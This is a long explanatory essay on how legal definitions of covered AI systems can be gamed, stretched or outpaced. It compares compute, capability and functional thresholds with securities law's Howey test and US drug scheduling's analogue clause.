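# How legal definitions of covered AI systems are gamed, stretched or outpaced, and which ones hold up

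## What a coverage definition does and the three ways it fails

A coverage definition is the part of a law that determines which products, systems or companies the law binds. It usually appears in a section of defined terms, and the law's other provisions depend on it. For example, a duty to test every "covered model" for safety does not apply to a developer whose model falls outside the definition. The defined words need not have their everyday meaning. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares statutes to a simple code in which a short term stands for a much longer phrase written elsewhere.

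Legislatures have long written such definitions for investments, drugs and medical devices, but the first definition of AI in a US federal statute dates only from 2018, in a defence authorisation act. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) write in their handbook, *Defining Technologies of our Time*, that almost every legal definition of AI since then derives from one of four families of wording. They assume that no single definition is correct, because wording that suits a defence budget may not suit a law on hiring software.

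When a definition is vague, some companies will comply with duties they do not have, to be safe, and others will guess wrong and pay a penalty. The public gets less protection and more litigation. A clear definition is vulnerable in another way, because a company can read it before deciding how to design its product, what to call it, and which legal entity will make and sell it.

### Gaming, stretching and outpacing

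Suppose a city licenses motorcycles because fast ones injure pedestrians. Its ordinance covers any two-wheeled vehicle with a petrol engine above 50 cubic centimetres "or similar power".

Gaming means changing a product, a label or a company structure to fall outside a definition while the risk the definition was meant to cover remains. For example, if a definition covers only two-wheeled machines, a manufacturer can avoid it by adding a small third wheel to its fastest machine, which still goes as fast as before.

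A judge then rules that an electric cargo bike has "similar power", although nobody sold such bikes when the city council voted. This is stretching, where a court or agency reads a definition to cover things its drafters did not have in mind. The judge's reading happens to serve the ordinance's purpose, but a ruling that covered two-wheeled garden tractors would also be stretching, and it would protect nobody.

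Meanwhile, engineers who care only about fuel economy build a 45 cc engine that does what once took 80 cc. This is outpacing, in which technical change leaves a definition covering the wrong things even though nobody tried to evade it. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the unit of measurement became useless. Cavello and colleagues recount that after ChatGPT was released in 2022, drafters revisited definitions that described what AI systems can do, to make sure they covered software that generates text and images. Definitions based on whether software makes or informs a decision about a person needed no change.

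The manufacturer that adds a third wheel is avoiding the rule lawfully, while one that sells an 80 cc motorcycle with a plate reading "49 cc" is in breach of it. The two cases call for different remedies. Inspectors and fines can deal with a false plate. To stop the third wheel, the city can only reword its rule or add an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards arrangements made chiefly to escape a rule. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of workshops on regulating advanced AI, give an example from banking. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers avoided the reports by splitting large sums into smaller ones. Congress later made it a crime to split cash transactions to evade the report.

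### Covering too much and covering too little

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. Most definitions are both. The motorcycle ordinance covers a collector's antique that never leaves the garage and misses the three-wheeler.

Drafters can join two tests with "or" to reduce under-inclusion or with "and" to reduce over-inclusion, but each choice increases the risk of the other error. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used each in turn within months. The version that the state senate passed in May of that year covered models above a set amount of training computation *or* models that one could expect to perform as well as those, in order to catch capable models that future developers would build with less computation. The final version dropped the performance test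 and covered only models above the computation figure *and* above $100 million in training cost. The cost test addressed the concern that, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed computation figure might one day bind small firms.

How much either error matters depends on what the law requires of those it covers. If the only duty is to register a model with the government, a developer covered by mistake loses a few hours. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for simple numeric thresholds, but concedes that a law restricting how companies may release their models would need more careful criteria. Light duties do not make under-inclusion less serious in the same way, because a model outside the definition escapes every duty in the law.

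### What the technical terms mean

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the model data and adjusting them to improve its outputs. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Later stages shape what the model does with that ability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective dataset. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, such as solving problems or writing code, and rewards good attempts.

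Inference is the use of a model after training, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability. This matters for coverage because the smaller model may fall below a threshold that the larger one crossed.

A foundation model is trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The term comes from Stanford in 2021, and the European legal term for much the same thing is "general-purpose AI model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, though each law defines the term differently. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier". If it means the cutting edge, older models leave the category as better ones appear. If it means any model above a certain level of danger, the category only grows, and after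 some years it includes many models that are far behind the best. Toner and Fist prefer the first meaning because they think governments most need to see what is new.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, so the two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second and so executes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

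### Proxies, and what happens when a proxy becomes a limit

No agency can tell by inspecting a model how much harm it will do, so drafters use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. AI law relies on a chain of proxies, which Heim and Koessler describe. More training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to someone with bad intentions and because more people will rely on it.

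None of these links is fully reliable. The first rests on scaling laws, which are patterns observed in past models and are not guaranteed to hold for future ones. The second can fail when two particular models are compared. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that loss measures. The last link is unreliable because the danger from a given capability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can withstand an attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but supports using it to trigger closer examination.

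The errors described so far are honest ones. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, concerns how people respond to a measure: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A number tracks what it stands for while nothing depends on it, because nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Once the number triggers a burden, people will look for ways to change it without changing anything else.

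A proposal of November 2026 shows the mechanism with unusual clarity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and hold off from crossing each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. This would be a voluntary limit among companies, not a statute, but it has the same structure as a coverage definition with a number in it. If a model assigns probability $p_i$ to each successive piece of a text that is $N$ pieces long, then

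$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A better model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next, so its perplexity is lower. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude way to evade a perplexity limit, which is to build a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns probability zero to any Z in the test text. Because perplexity is calculated from the logarithms of these probabilities, a single zero makes it infinite, even though the model is about as capable as before.

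An auditor would spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases in which nobody can tell whether a trick has occurred. A company might have sound engineering reasons to switch to a training objective other than predicting the next piece of text, or to change how it cuts text into pieces. Motive separates gaming from outpacing, and it is hard to prove. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they expect people to notice gross abuse and amend the standard. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is less enthusiastic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One of them, according to 凤凰网, is that a developer can make the number look worse at almost no cost.

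Goodhart's law affects some proxies more than others, depending on how easily a developer can change the number without changing what it stands for. Heim and Koessler argue that this is hard with training compute because, for a given architecture and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. By contrast, a developer might deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without making the model less capable. Toner and Fist are less confident about compute, because strict duties would give developers a strong incentive to be creative in how they account for it. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, since Heim and Koessler are discussing the compute a developer uses, and Toner and Fist the compute it reports. If the counting rules are loose, developers can game a definition through their reporting even when it is hard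 to game through actual use.

### Rules and standards

A coverage definition can be written as a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour is a rule, because the lawmaker decides in advance how fast is too fast. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic analysis of this choice, compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write because someone must work out the answer beforehand, while standards usually cost more to apply because every driver has to predict what a judge will think and every judge has to work out the answer afresh.

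Whether a rule or a standard takes less effort overall depends on how often the situation recurs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard takes 10 to write and 4 each time. After $n$ applications, the rule has taken $100 + n$ units and the standard $10 + 4n$. The totals are equal at $n = 30$, and after that the rule takes less. Speeding happens every day, so a rule takes far less effort overall. For a situation that may arise twice in a decade, and differently each time, working out the answer in advance is mostly wasted effort.

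For AI, this arithmetic favours a standard, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and the technology changes so fast that a rule may need rewriting before it has been applied thirty times. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, whereas it can test the model's abilities only once the model exists. This favours a rule for duties that apply during training, such as guarding the model against theft.

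Kaplow also distinguishes between using a rule and keeping it simple, which drafters tend to confuse. When a rule is over- or under-inclusive, the fault often lies in its simplicity, and rules can be detailed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set one compute threshold for models in general and a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Detail reduces error, but it also makes a rule more work to write and keep current.

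### Six ways to draw the line

Six drafting choices recur in AI law and in the older fields it borrows from, and many statutes combine two or three of them.

- A functional test asks what a thing does or is for, whatever its form or name, as US securities law does with its "investment contract"; it appeals to regulators and courts that expect sellers to relabel their products.
- An enumerated list names the covered items one by one or class by class, often with a catch-all clause for unlisted items that resemble them, and suits enforcement agencies and manufacturers who want to look up the answer.
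- A compute threshold covers a model once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP, and finds its defenders among researchers such as Heim and Koessler, who want a cheap first filter that works before a model is finished.
- A capability threshold covers a model once it can perform certain tasks at a certain level; safety researchers who fear particular abilities, such as help with building weapons, tend to prefer it.
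- A company threshold covers a developer by its size, for instance its revenue or research spending, and attracts legislators who want to spare start-ups as well as scholars who think that the danger lies in how a developer runs its whole operation.
- A use-based definition covers an AI system by the decision or task it is used for, such as hiring or lending, and has the support of civil rights advocates and of many technology companies that would rather see governments regulate applications than models.

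## Functional tests: how securities law defines an investment contract

The Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who sells a security to the American public to register it first and disclose facts about the business behind it, unless an exemption applies. Congress defined "security" mainly by listing instruments, such as notes, stock, bonds, debentures, voting-trust certificates, and fractional interests in oil and gas rights. The list also includes "investment contract", which Congress left undefined.

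The list settles most cases, such as a company issuing ordinary shares. The open term is there for arrangements that nobody had thought of by 1933. Sellers can design around a fixed definition, but under a functional test a court judges the product after they have designed it. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1990 that a more determinate definition would let sellers escape it by creating new instruments. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) quotes that passage; it was issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, and the CFTC, which oversees futures and commodities trading. Federal courts have found investment contracts in sales that no legislature would have thought to list, including sales of beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky.

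### Orange groves with a service contract

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company planted about 500 acres of citrus a year in Lake County, Florida, kept half and offered the rest to the public to finance more planting. Each buyer received a deed to a narrow strip of land. The buyer could also sign a service contract, generally for ten years with no right to cancel, under which a sister company would tend the strip and pick and sell the fruit.

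Many buyers were guests at a resort hotel that Howey ran beside the groves. Most lived outside Florida and knew nothing about growing oranges. The company had told them of a 20% profit in the 1943–44 season. Of 42 buyers in one period, 31 bought less than five acres each, averaging 1.33 acres. No fences separated the plots. The companies pooled the fruit, so owners were entitled to a share of the net profits but not to the oranges from their own trees.

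On paper, Howey had sold land and its sister company had sold farm services. Two lower courts accepted that description. The Supreme Court read the documents together and found an investment contract, which has four elements:

- **An investment of money.** The buyers paid for their strips.
- **A common enterprise.** The strips were too small to farm alone and made economic sense only as parts of one large grove.
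- **An expectation of profits.** The buyers had no wish to live on the land or work it.
- **Profits "solely" from the efforts of the promoter or a third party.** The sister company had the tractors, the staff and full control of the harvest.

The SEC now counts three elements because it treats the last two as one. The Court took the definition from state courts, which had developed it while applying older state investment laws. The justices assumed that Congress had borrowed the term with that meaning, and they called the definition "a flexible rather than a static principle".

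Two other parts of the ruling made the test stricter. Howey was liable even for sales to people who had declined the service contract, because the Act also covers offers, and an honest mistake about the law was no excuse. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, objecting that a test built to catch evaders would be over-inclusive. He noted that every buyer had inspected the land and that nine of the 51 had not taken the service contract. Other sellers might use such an arrangement to evade the Act, he wrote, but that did not make Howey's evasive.

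### How courts answered later redesigns

The word "solely" gave sellers an obvious way to try to avoid the definition. Glenn W. Turner's company sold self-improvement courses called "Dare to Be Great", and the more expensive packages let buyers earn commissions by bringing in new customers. The company argued that buyers' profits did not come solely from others because the buyers did some of the work. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Glenn W. Turner Enterprises, Inc.* (1973), the Ninth Circuit saw that a literal reading would let any seller escape by requiring a little effort from the buyer. It asked instead whether other people's efforts were "the undeniably significant ones" in the success or failure of the business. Turner's staff ran the sales meetings and made the pitch, so the scheme was covered. The next year, the Fifth Circuit applied similar reasoning to Turner's cosmetics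 business in *SEC v. Koscot Interplanetary, Inc.* (1974), where the SEC challenged the recruitment scheme but not the sale of cosmetics. *What Is a "Security"?* (1974), a law review article, described an "accelerating" erosion of the 1946 definition.

Another redesign gives investors control on paper. In *SEC v. Merchant Capital* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit considered partnerships that bought overdue consumer debts. The partners had the right to vote and to remove the manager. But they had no experience in the debt business and little practical chance of using those powers, so the court treated their interests as investment contracts.

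Courts have also used the test to exclude transactions. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), tenants of Co-op City, a vast non-profit housing development in New York, had to buy $1,800 of "stock" to get a four-room apartment. The shares paid no dividends, and a departing tenant generally had to offer them back at the original price. A definition based only on the word "stock" would have covered these shares, but the Supreme Court held that they were not securities because the tenants were buying a place to live. It looked to the economics of the transaction, "not the name appended thereto".

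Ten years later, in *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985), the Court limited this reasoning. Investors who had bought an entire lumber company argued that the securities laws protected them, and the sellers replied that buying a whole business is not an investment in the ordinary sense. The Court sided with the buyers because the shares had the usual features of stock, such as dividends, voting rights and the capacity to rise in value. Courts apply the functional test, which looks at economic purpose, only when an instrument lacks either the name or the normal features of something on the list.

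*SEC v. Edwards* (2004) closed another gap, for schemes that promise a fixed return. ETS Payphones sold pay phones for about $7,000 each, leased them back and promised buyers $82 a month, a return of 14% a year. About 10,000 people invested $300 million before the company went bankrupt. An appeals court ruled for the company's founder, reasoning that a fixed payment was not the kind of profit *Howey* required. In its brief, the Justice Department reminded the Supreme Court that Congress had set out to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called". The justices unanimously sided with the government, reasoning that a seller could otherwise escape the Act simply by promising a rate of return.

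### Notes and the four factors of *Reves*

Notes, which are written promises to repay money, needed different treatment. The word is on the list, but it also describes home mortgages and car loans. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas had sold notes to its members and the public under the name "Investment Program", and some 1,600 people held about $10 million of them when it went bankrupt. The Supreme Court began from a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats a thing as covered unless someone shows that it should not be. Every note is presumed to be a security. A seller can rebut the presumption by showing that the note closely resembles a type that courts have already excluded, such as a consumer loan, or that they should add a new type to the exclusions. Four factors decide the matter:

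1. Why the parties made the deal. A seller raising money for a business and a buyer seeking profit point towards a security; financing the purchase of a car points away.
2. How the seller distributed the notes, and in particular whether the public could buy or trade them.
3. What the investing public would reasonably take them to be.
4. Whether something else, such as another regulatory scheme, already reduces the risk enough to make the Securities Act unnecessary.

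The cooperative lost on all four factors. On the fourth, its notes were uninsured and no other federal regime protected the holders. That factor is useful because it can keep a broad definition from applying where another law already protects investors. The presumption also removes some of the uncertainty that *Howey* creates, since a seller of notes knows that they are presumed to be securities and that the seller must show otherwise.

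### Crypto tokens

Crypto tokens are digital units recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They have been the hardest case for the test because a token can serve as a currency, a ticket, a share or several of these at once, and its developer can change those functions by rewriting code.

In 2016 an organisation called The DAO sold tokens for cryptocurrency then worth about $150 million. It planned to fund projects and pass any profits to token holders, who would vote on which projects to back. In a July 2017 report, the SEC concluded that the tokens were investment contracts. Holders could vote only on proposals that a group of curators had approved, so the votes gave them little control. The agency brought no charges, and the report served as a warning.

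Some lawyers then proposed a sale in two steps. The company first sells wealthy investors a contract for future tokens, treating the contract as a security and using an exemption for private sales. It delivers the tokens once the network is running, when, the lawyers argued, they are ordinary goods that anyone can trade. Telegram, the messaging company, raised $1.7 billion this way in 2018. In March 2020 a federal judge in New York treated both steps as a single scheme to pass the tokens to the public through the first buyers, and blocked delivery. Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty. Kik, another messaging company, had raised about half of its $100 million from private buyers and the rest in a public sale that opened a day after the private one closed. A second New York judge ruled in September 2020 that the two sales were one offering. Both judges, like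 those in *Howey*, treated as one transaction what the seller had presented as separate ones.

Three years later, two judges in that same court disagreed over whether tokens sold on exchanges were investment contracts. The SEC had sued Ripple in 2020 over its sales of a token called XRP. On 13 July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions, worth about $729 million, were investment contracts, but that its sales on exchanges, worth slightly more, were not. An exchange matches buyers and sellers anonymously, so these buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. In her view, they therefore had no comparable reason to expect Ripple to use it to earn them a profit. On 31 July Judge Jed Rakoff rejected that distinction in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had lost about $40 billion in value the year before. He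 reasoned that Terraform had promoted its plans to everyone, so a person who bought on an exchange had as much reason to rely on them as one who bought directly.

Rakoff's reading fits *Howey* better. The orange-grove buyers relied on the service company's work, and they would have relied on it just as much if they had bought their strips through an anonymous broker. Torres's reading also gives institutions more protection than small investors, who need disclosure more. But no higher court chose between the two readings in Ripple's case. In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million over the institutional sales, and both sides appealed. The SEC, under new leadership, agreed to accept $50 million, but Torres refused to approve the change. In August 2025 the parties dropped their appeals, which left the original penalty and the ruling on exchange sales in place.

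### Where tokens stand in late 2026

In March 2026 the SEC sorted tokens into five classes. Digital commodities, such as Bitcoin, draw their value from a working network, and the SEC and CFTC name 16 examples, including XRP. Digital collectibles include art and "meme coins", which people trade for amusement or speculation. Digital tools do a practical job, as a ticket does. The two agencies do not regard these three classes as securities in themselves. Stablecoins, which aim to hold a steady value against something like the dollar, may or may not be securities. Digital securities, such as a share recorded on a blockchain, are securities.

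The SEC acknowledges that *Howey* remains binding. It treats a token as separate from the deal in which it is sold, just as an orange grove is not a security although a sale of groves can be. A token becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer promises essential managerial work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. It stops being subject to that contract when the issuer has kept the promise or publicly abandoned it. For tokens traded on exchanges, the question is whether buyers would still reasonably connect the promise with the token, which is closer to Rakoff's approach than to Torres's.

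Issuers can game one part of this reading. The SEC expects detailed promises, with milestones, staff and funding, to create an investment contract, and vague ones generally not to. An issuer can therefore reduce its chance of being covered by telling buyers less, even though the statute is meant to increase disclosure. The SEC would answer that nobody can reasonably rely on a promise with no plan behind it. That is true of careful buyers, but many token buyers are not careful and may rely on such a promise anyway.

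In August 2026 the SEC went further and proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. According to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), the proposal would exempt from registration token offerings of up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million a year. It would also create a safe harbour, a set of conditions that assure an issuer the definition no longer applies. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) explains that issuers would certify that their promised work was over, and the SEC could challenge the certificate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the proposal still leaves "investment contract" undefined.

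Congress has not settled the matter either. The Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages, would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with the CFTC taking the larger share. The House passed a version in 2025. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill failed a procedural vote there on 15 September 2026. The vote was 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026), and the bill was still stalled in early December.

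### Can a firm know in advance whether it is covered?

The main objection to functional tests is that a firm may learn only from a judge, years later, that the law applied to it. Crypto companies called the SEC's approach before 2025 "regulation by enforcement". Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Issues Landmark Interpretation Classifying Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws* describes businesses trying to work out the rules from the agency's lawsuits. The companies had reason to complain, since two judges in the same courthouse took opposite views of exchange sales within 18 days. The Supreme Court also reversed the appeals court in *Howey*, *Forman*, *Landreth*, *Reves* and *Edwards*. The justices choose hard cases and reverse most of those they take, so these reversals overstate how unpredictable the law is, but a firm's lawyers could hardly have been confident in any of the five.

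Defenders reply that this uncertainty is what deters redesign. A seller who cannot find the edge of a definition cannot position a product just beyond it. Some invented numbers show when that works. Suppose that compliance costs a firm $10 million, and that redesigning its product to avoid the definition costs $2 million. Under a fixed numerical definition the redesign saves $8 million with certainty. Under a functional test, there is some probability $p$ that the agency sues and a court looks through the redesign, with a penalty of $30 million. Redesign is then the worse choice when

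$$2 + 30p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.27$$

Suppose a firm's product falls outside the definition, but a court might cover it by mistake with probability $q$. The firm will comply needlessly or abandon the product if $30q > 10$, or when $q$ is above one third. The test therefore works well if courts usually see through sham redesigns and seldom mistake honest products for them, and a drafter should not seek uncertainty for its own sake. If the wording is so vague that both probabilities rise together, it deters honest firms as much as evasive ones.

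The record is good on the first probability. The optional service contract, the nominal effort from buyers, the fixed return, the voting rights that existed only on paper and the two-step token sale all failed in court. There is less evidence on honest products. Co-op City escaped coverage, but only after losing in the appeals court.

Yet the test was much better at catching redesigns than at preventing them. Kik opened its public sale seven weeks after the SEC published its DAO report, and Telegram started selling about six months after the report. Companies could raise large sums immediately, while a lawsuit was a distant possibility. Securities law can tolerate late enforcement better than most fields because the usual harm is lost money, and a court can order a company to give money back, as Telegram did.

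The probability of a lawsuit also depends on who runs the SEC. NPR observes that crypto regulation now changes with control of the White House. The phrase "investment contract" has not changed since 1933, but the SEC pursued crypto companies under President Biden and has pulled back under President Trump. The clearest example is LBRY Credits, a token whose issuer the SEC sued in 2021. The SEC won the next year, and the company later shut down. In 2026 the agency listed the token as a digital commodity. The two positions are formally consistent, because a token that is not a security can still be part of an investment contract. Paul Atkins concedes in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets* that only legislation can protect the new approach from a later regulator.

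Agencies can reduce the uncertainty without giving up the test. SEC staff issue no-action letters, which tell a company that they will not recommend enforcement if the facts are as it describes them. *The SEC Just Called Canton Coin a Digital Commodity, Not a Security* (Daodu, 2026) reports that one such letter, in November 2026, treated Canton Coin as a digital commodity. A letter binds the staff only on the facts it describes, so it gives other companies little to design around. A published safe harbour helps many more firms, but its limits are visible, and issuers will start to build products that fit just inside them.

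All this best supports using a functional test as Congress did, as an open term beside a list of named instruments. Ordinary sellers can check the list to see whether the law covers what they sell, so the uncertainty falls mostly on people selling something unusual. If the statute had only the open term, everyone would face that uncertainty.

### What an equivalent test for frontier AI would ask

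Such a test might cover any AI system that performs a wide range of tasks about as well as the best systems of its time and could do severe harm that outsiders must rely on the developer to prevent. How the developer trained, named or packaged the system would not matter. The reliance on the developer corresponds to *Howey*'s "efforts of others", since the public depends on a developer's testing and security much as grove buyers depended on a company to do work they could not do themselves. Unlike a capability threshold, the test would not specify particular tasks or scores.

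A court could then judge the likely redesigns by what they do rather than by their form. Distilling a large model into a smaller one would not avoid coverage if the smaller one did much the same things. If a developer split one general model into ten specialised ones behind a single chat window, a judge could consider the ten together, as the Supreme Court did with Howey's deeds and service contracts. It would not matter which affiliate owned which part.

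However, these elements would be harder to prove than *Howey*'s. A promoter knows what he has promised, and a judge can read the brochure, but a developer may not know what its model can do until long after training. The model's capabilities also change when users connect it to new tools. Whether a model performs "about as well as the best" depends on what competitors release, so a developer's status could change without any action on its part. Applying *Howey*'s rule that honest mistakes are no excuse would be harsh on a company in that position. And if the harm is a cyberattack or an epidemic, a later ruling that the developer should have taken precautions would not undo it.

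Courts have had 80 years to interpret *Howey*'s test for an investment contract, a term Minnesota's supreme court had already defined by 1920. "Frontier model" has no such history and will acquire one slowly. Thousands of companies issue securities, and investors can bring their own lawsuits under the securities laws, so judges constantly have to decide what counts as an investment contract. California and New York leave enforcement of their frontier AI laws to state officials, and those laws bind only a handful of developers. Litigation also moves more slowly than the technology. When the SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, OpenAI's leading language model was GPT-3. The parties moved to drop their appeals on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.

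The EU's AI Act contains some functional wording. It defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the developer markets it. In July 2025, before any court had interpreted the phrase, the European Commission issued guidelines that gave developers an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language, images or video.

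## Lists with catch-all clauses: how drug law schedules substances

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules and makes it a crime to manufacture or distribute them without authorisation. Congress wrote the original entries itself. In *Title 21* of the U.S. Code (2018), Schedule I opens with 42 opiates and 22 opium derivatives, each by name. Heroin is on the list, so someone selling it in the United States doesn't have to predict whether the law covers it, whereas a company selling orange groves in 1946 had to predict how a judge would read "investment contract".

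The main reason to prefer a list is that people can go to prison for breaking drug law, and the US Constitution bars punishment under a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that police can enforce it as they please. With a list, the seller, the police officer and the juror all look up the same entry, and a laboratory can test whether a powder matches it. Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) argue in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for two convicted drug makers, that Congress or an agency lists a drug in public before anyone faces trial, while jurors applying an open-ended clause decide in private, after the fact, and only for the defendant in front of them. Lists also limit over-inclusion, since the government must normally gather evidence about a drug before adding it.

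To avoid a list like this one, a seller has to change the molecule rather than the label, because an entry applies to the substance under any official, common, chemical or brand name. The entry usually also covers close chemical relatives, such as the drug's salts and its isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement).

### How a drug gets onto the schedules

Each schedule requires its own findings.

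| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and no accepted safety under medical supervision | No finding required | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Severe | Fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Phenobarbital |
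| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Medicines with a little codeine |

The Attorney General, who delegates the work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), can add a drug by making a rule after offering a hearing. The section of the Code titled *Authority and criteria for classification of substances* lists eight factors to weigh, including the drug's pharmacology, its pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. The health department supplies a scientific evaluation.

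That takes time, so in 1984 Congress created a faster route, temporary scheduling, for drugs that pose an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA publishes a notice, waits at least 30 days and then places the drug in Schedule I. It has to consider only three of the eight factors, and nobody can ask a court to review the order itself. The listing lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by up to a year while it works on a permanent rule. Before 2012, the listing lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. The Department of Justice describes an early use, in October 1987, against a stimulant called 4-methylaminorex, with the street name "Euphoria". The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in 1991 after two defendants challenged it.

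### Staying one molecule ahead

"Spice" is dried plant material laced with a synthetic cannabinoid, a chemical that acts on the same receptors in the brain as cannabis. Until 2010 the usual ingredient was JWH-018. The DEA gave notice that it would list JWH-018, and by the time the listing took effect on 1 March 2011, makers had switched to AM-2201, which differs by a single fluorine atom. Congress listed AM-2201 in July 2012. By then many makers were using XLR-11, which was not listed until May 2013.

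One of those makers was Zencense, a Florida company with about 140 employees. Judge Collins, in *USA v. Galecki* (2023), recounts the trial of its two founders. A saleswoman explained the ingredient changes by saying "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". The company learned when to change its recipe from the same advance notice that makes a list fair.

Sellers of "bath salts" did the same with synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants. Many European countries also ban drugs by name, and the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) tracks new ones. According to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), the agency was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2025, including 50 that laboratories had reported for the first time that year. According to the agency's earlier reports, this annual number of first-time reports peaked at 101 in 2014, fell to 51 in 2017 and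 26 in 2023, then rose to 47 in 2024.

Some of the redesigns were simple, changing only the length of a chain of carbon atoms. HHC, a relative of the main active ingredient in cannabis, has a side chain of five carbons and came under international control in December 2025. Sellers already had HHC-P, which has seven, and during 2025 laboratories in Ireland and Italy reported versions with eight and nine.

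### The analogue clause of 1986

Congress saw the problem early and added a catch-all clause. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it meets three tests:

1. Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than such a drug's, or the seller represents or intends that it does.
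3. The seller intends it for human consumption.

Most courts require a substance to meet both the structure and effect tests, although the statute's wording leaves room to argue that either is enough. A House bill had joined the two tests with "and", but Congress dropped the word from the final text without explanation. If effect alone were enough, concentrated caffeine could count as an illegal stimulant, and so could powdered sugar if a dealer called it cocaine.

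Sellers exploited the consumption test by printing "not for human consumption" on the packets. Zencense called its product potpourri and told staff to say "aromas", never "flavours". But it charged shops about $7.50 a gram, more than 90 times the price of real potpourri, and its sales staff had a script instructing them to hang up on shops that did not sell pipes. In 2018 Congress provided that such a label is not enough by itself to show that a drug was not intended for human consumption. Courts may also consider the product's price, its marketing and whether it is useful for its supposed purpose.

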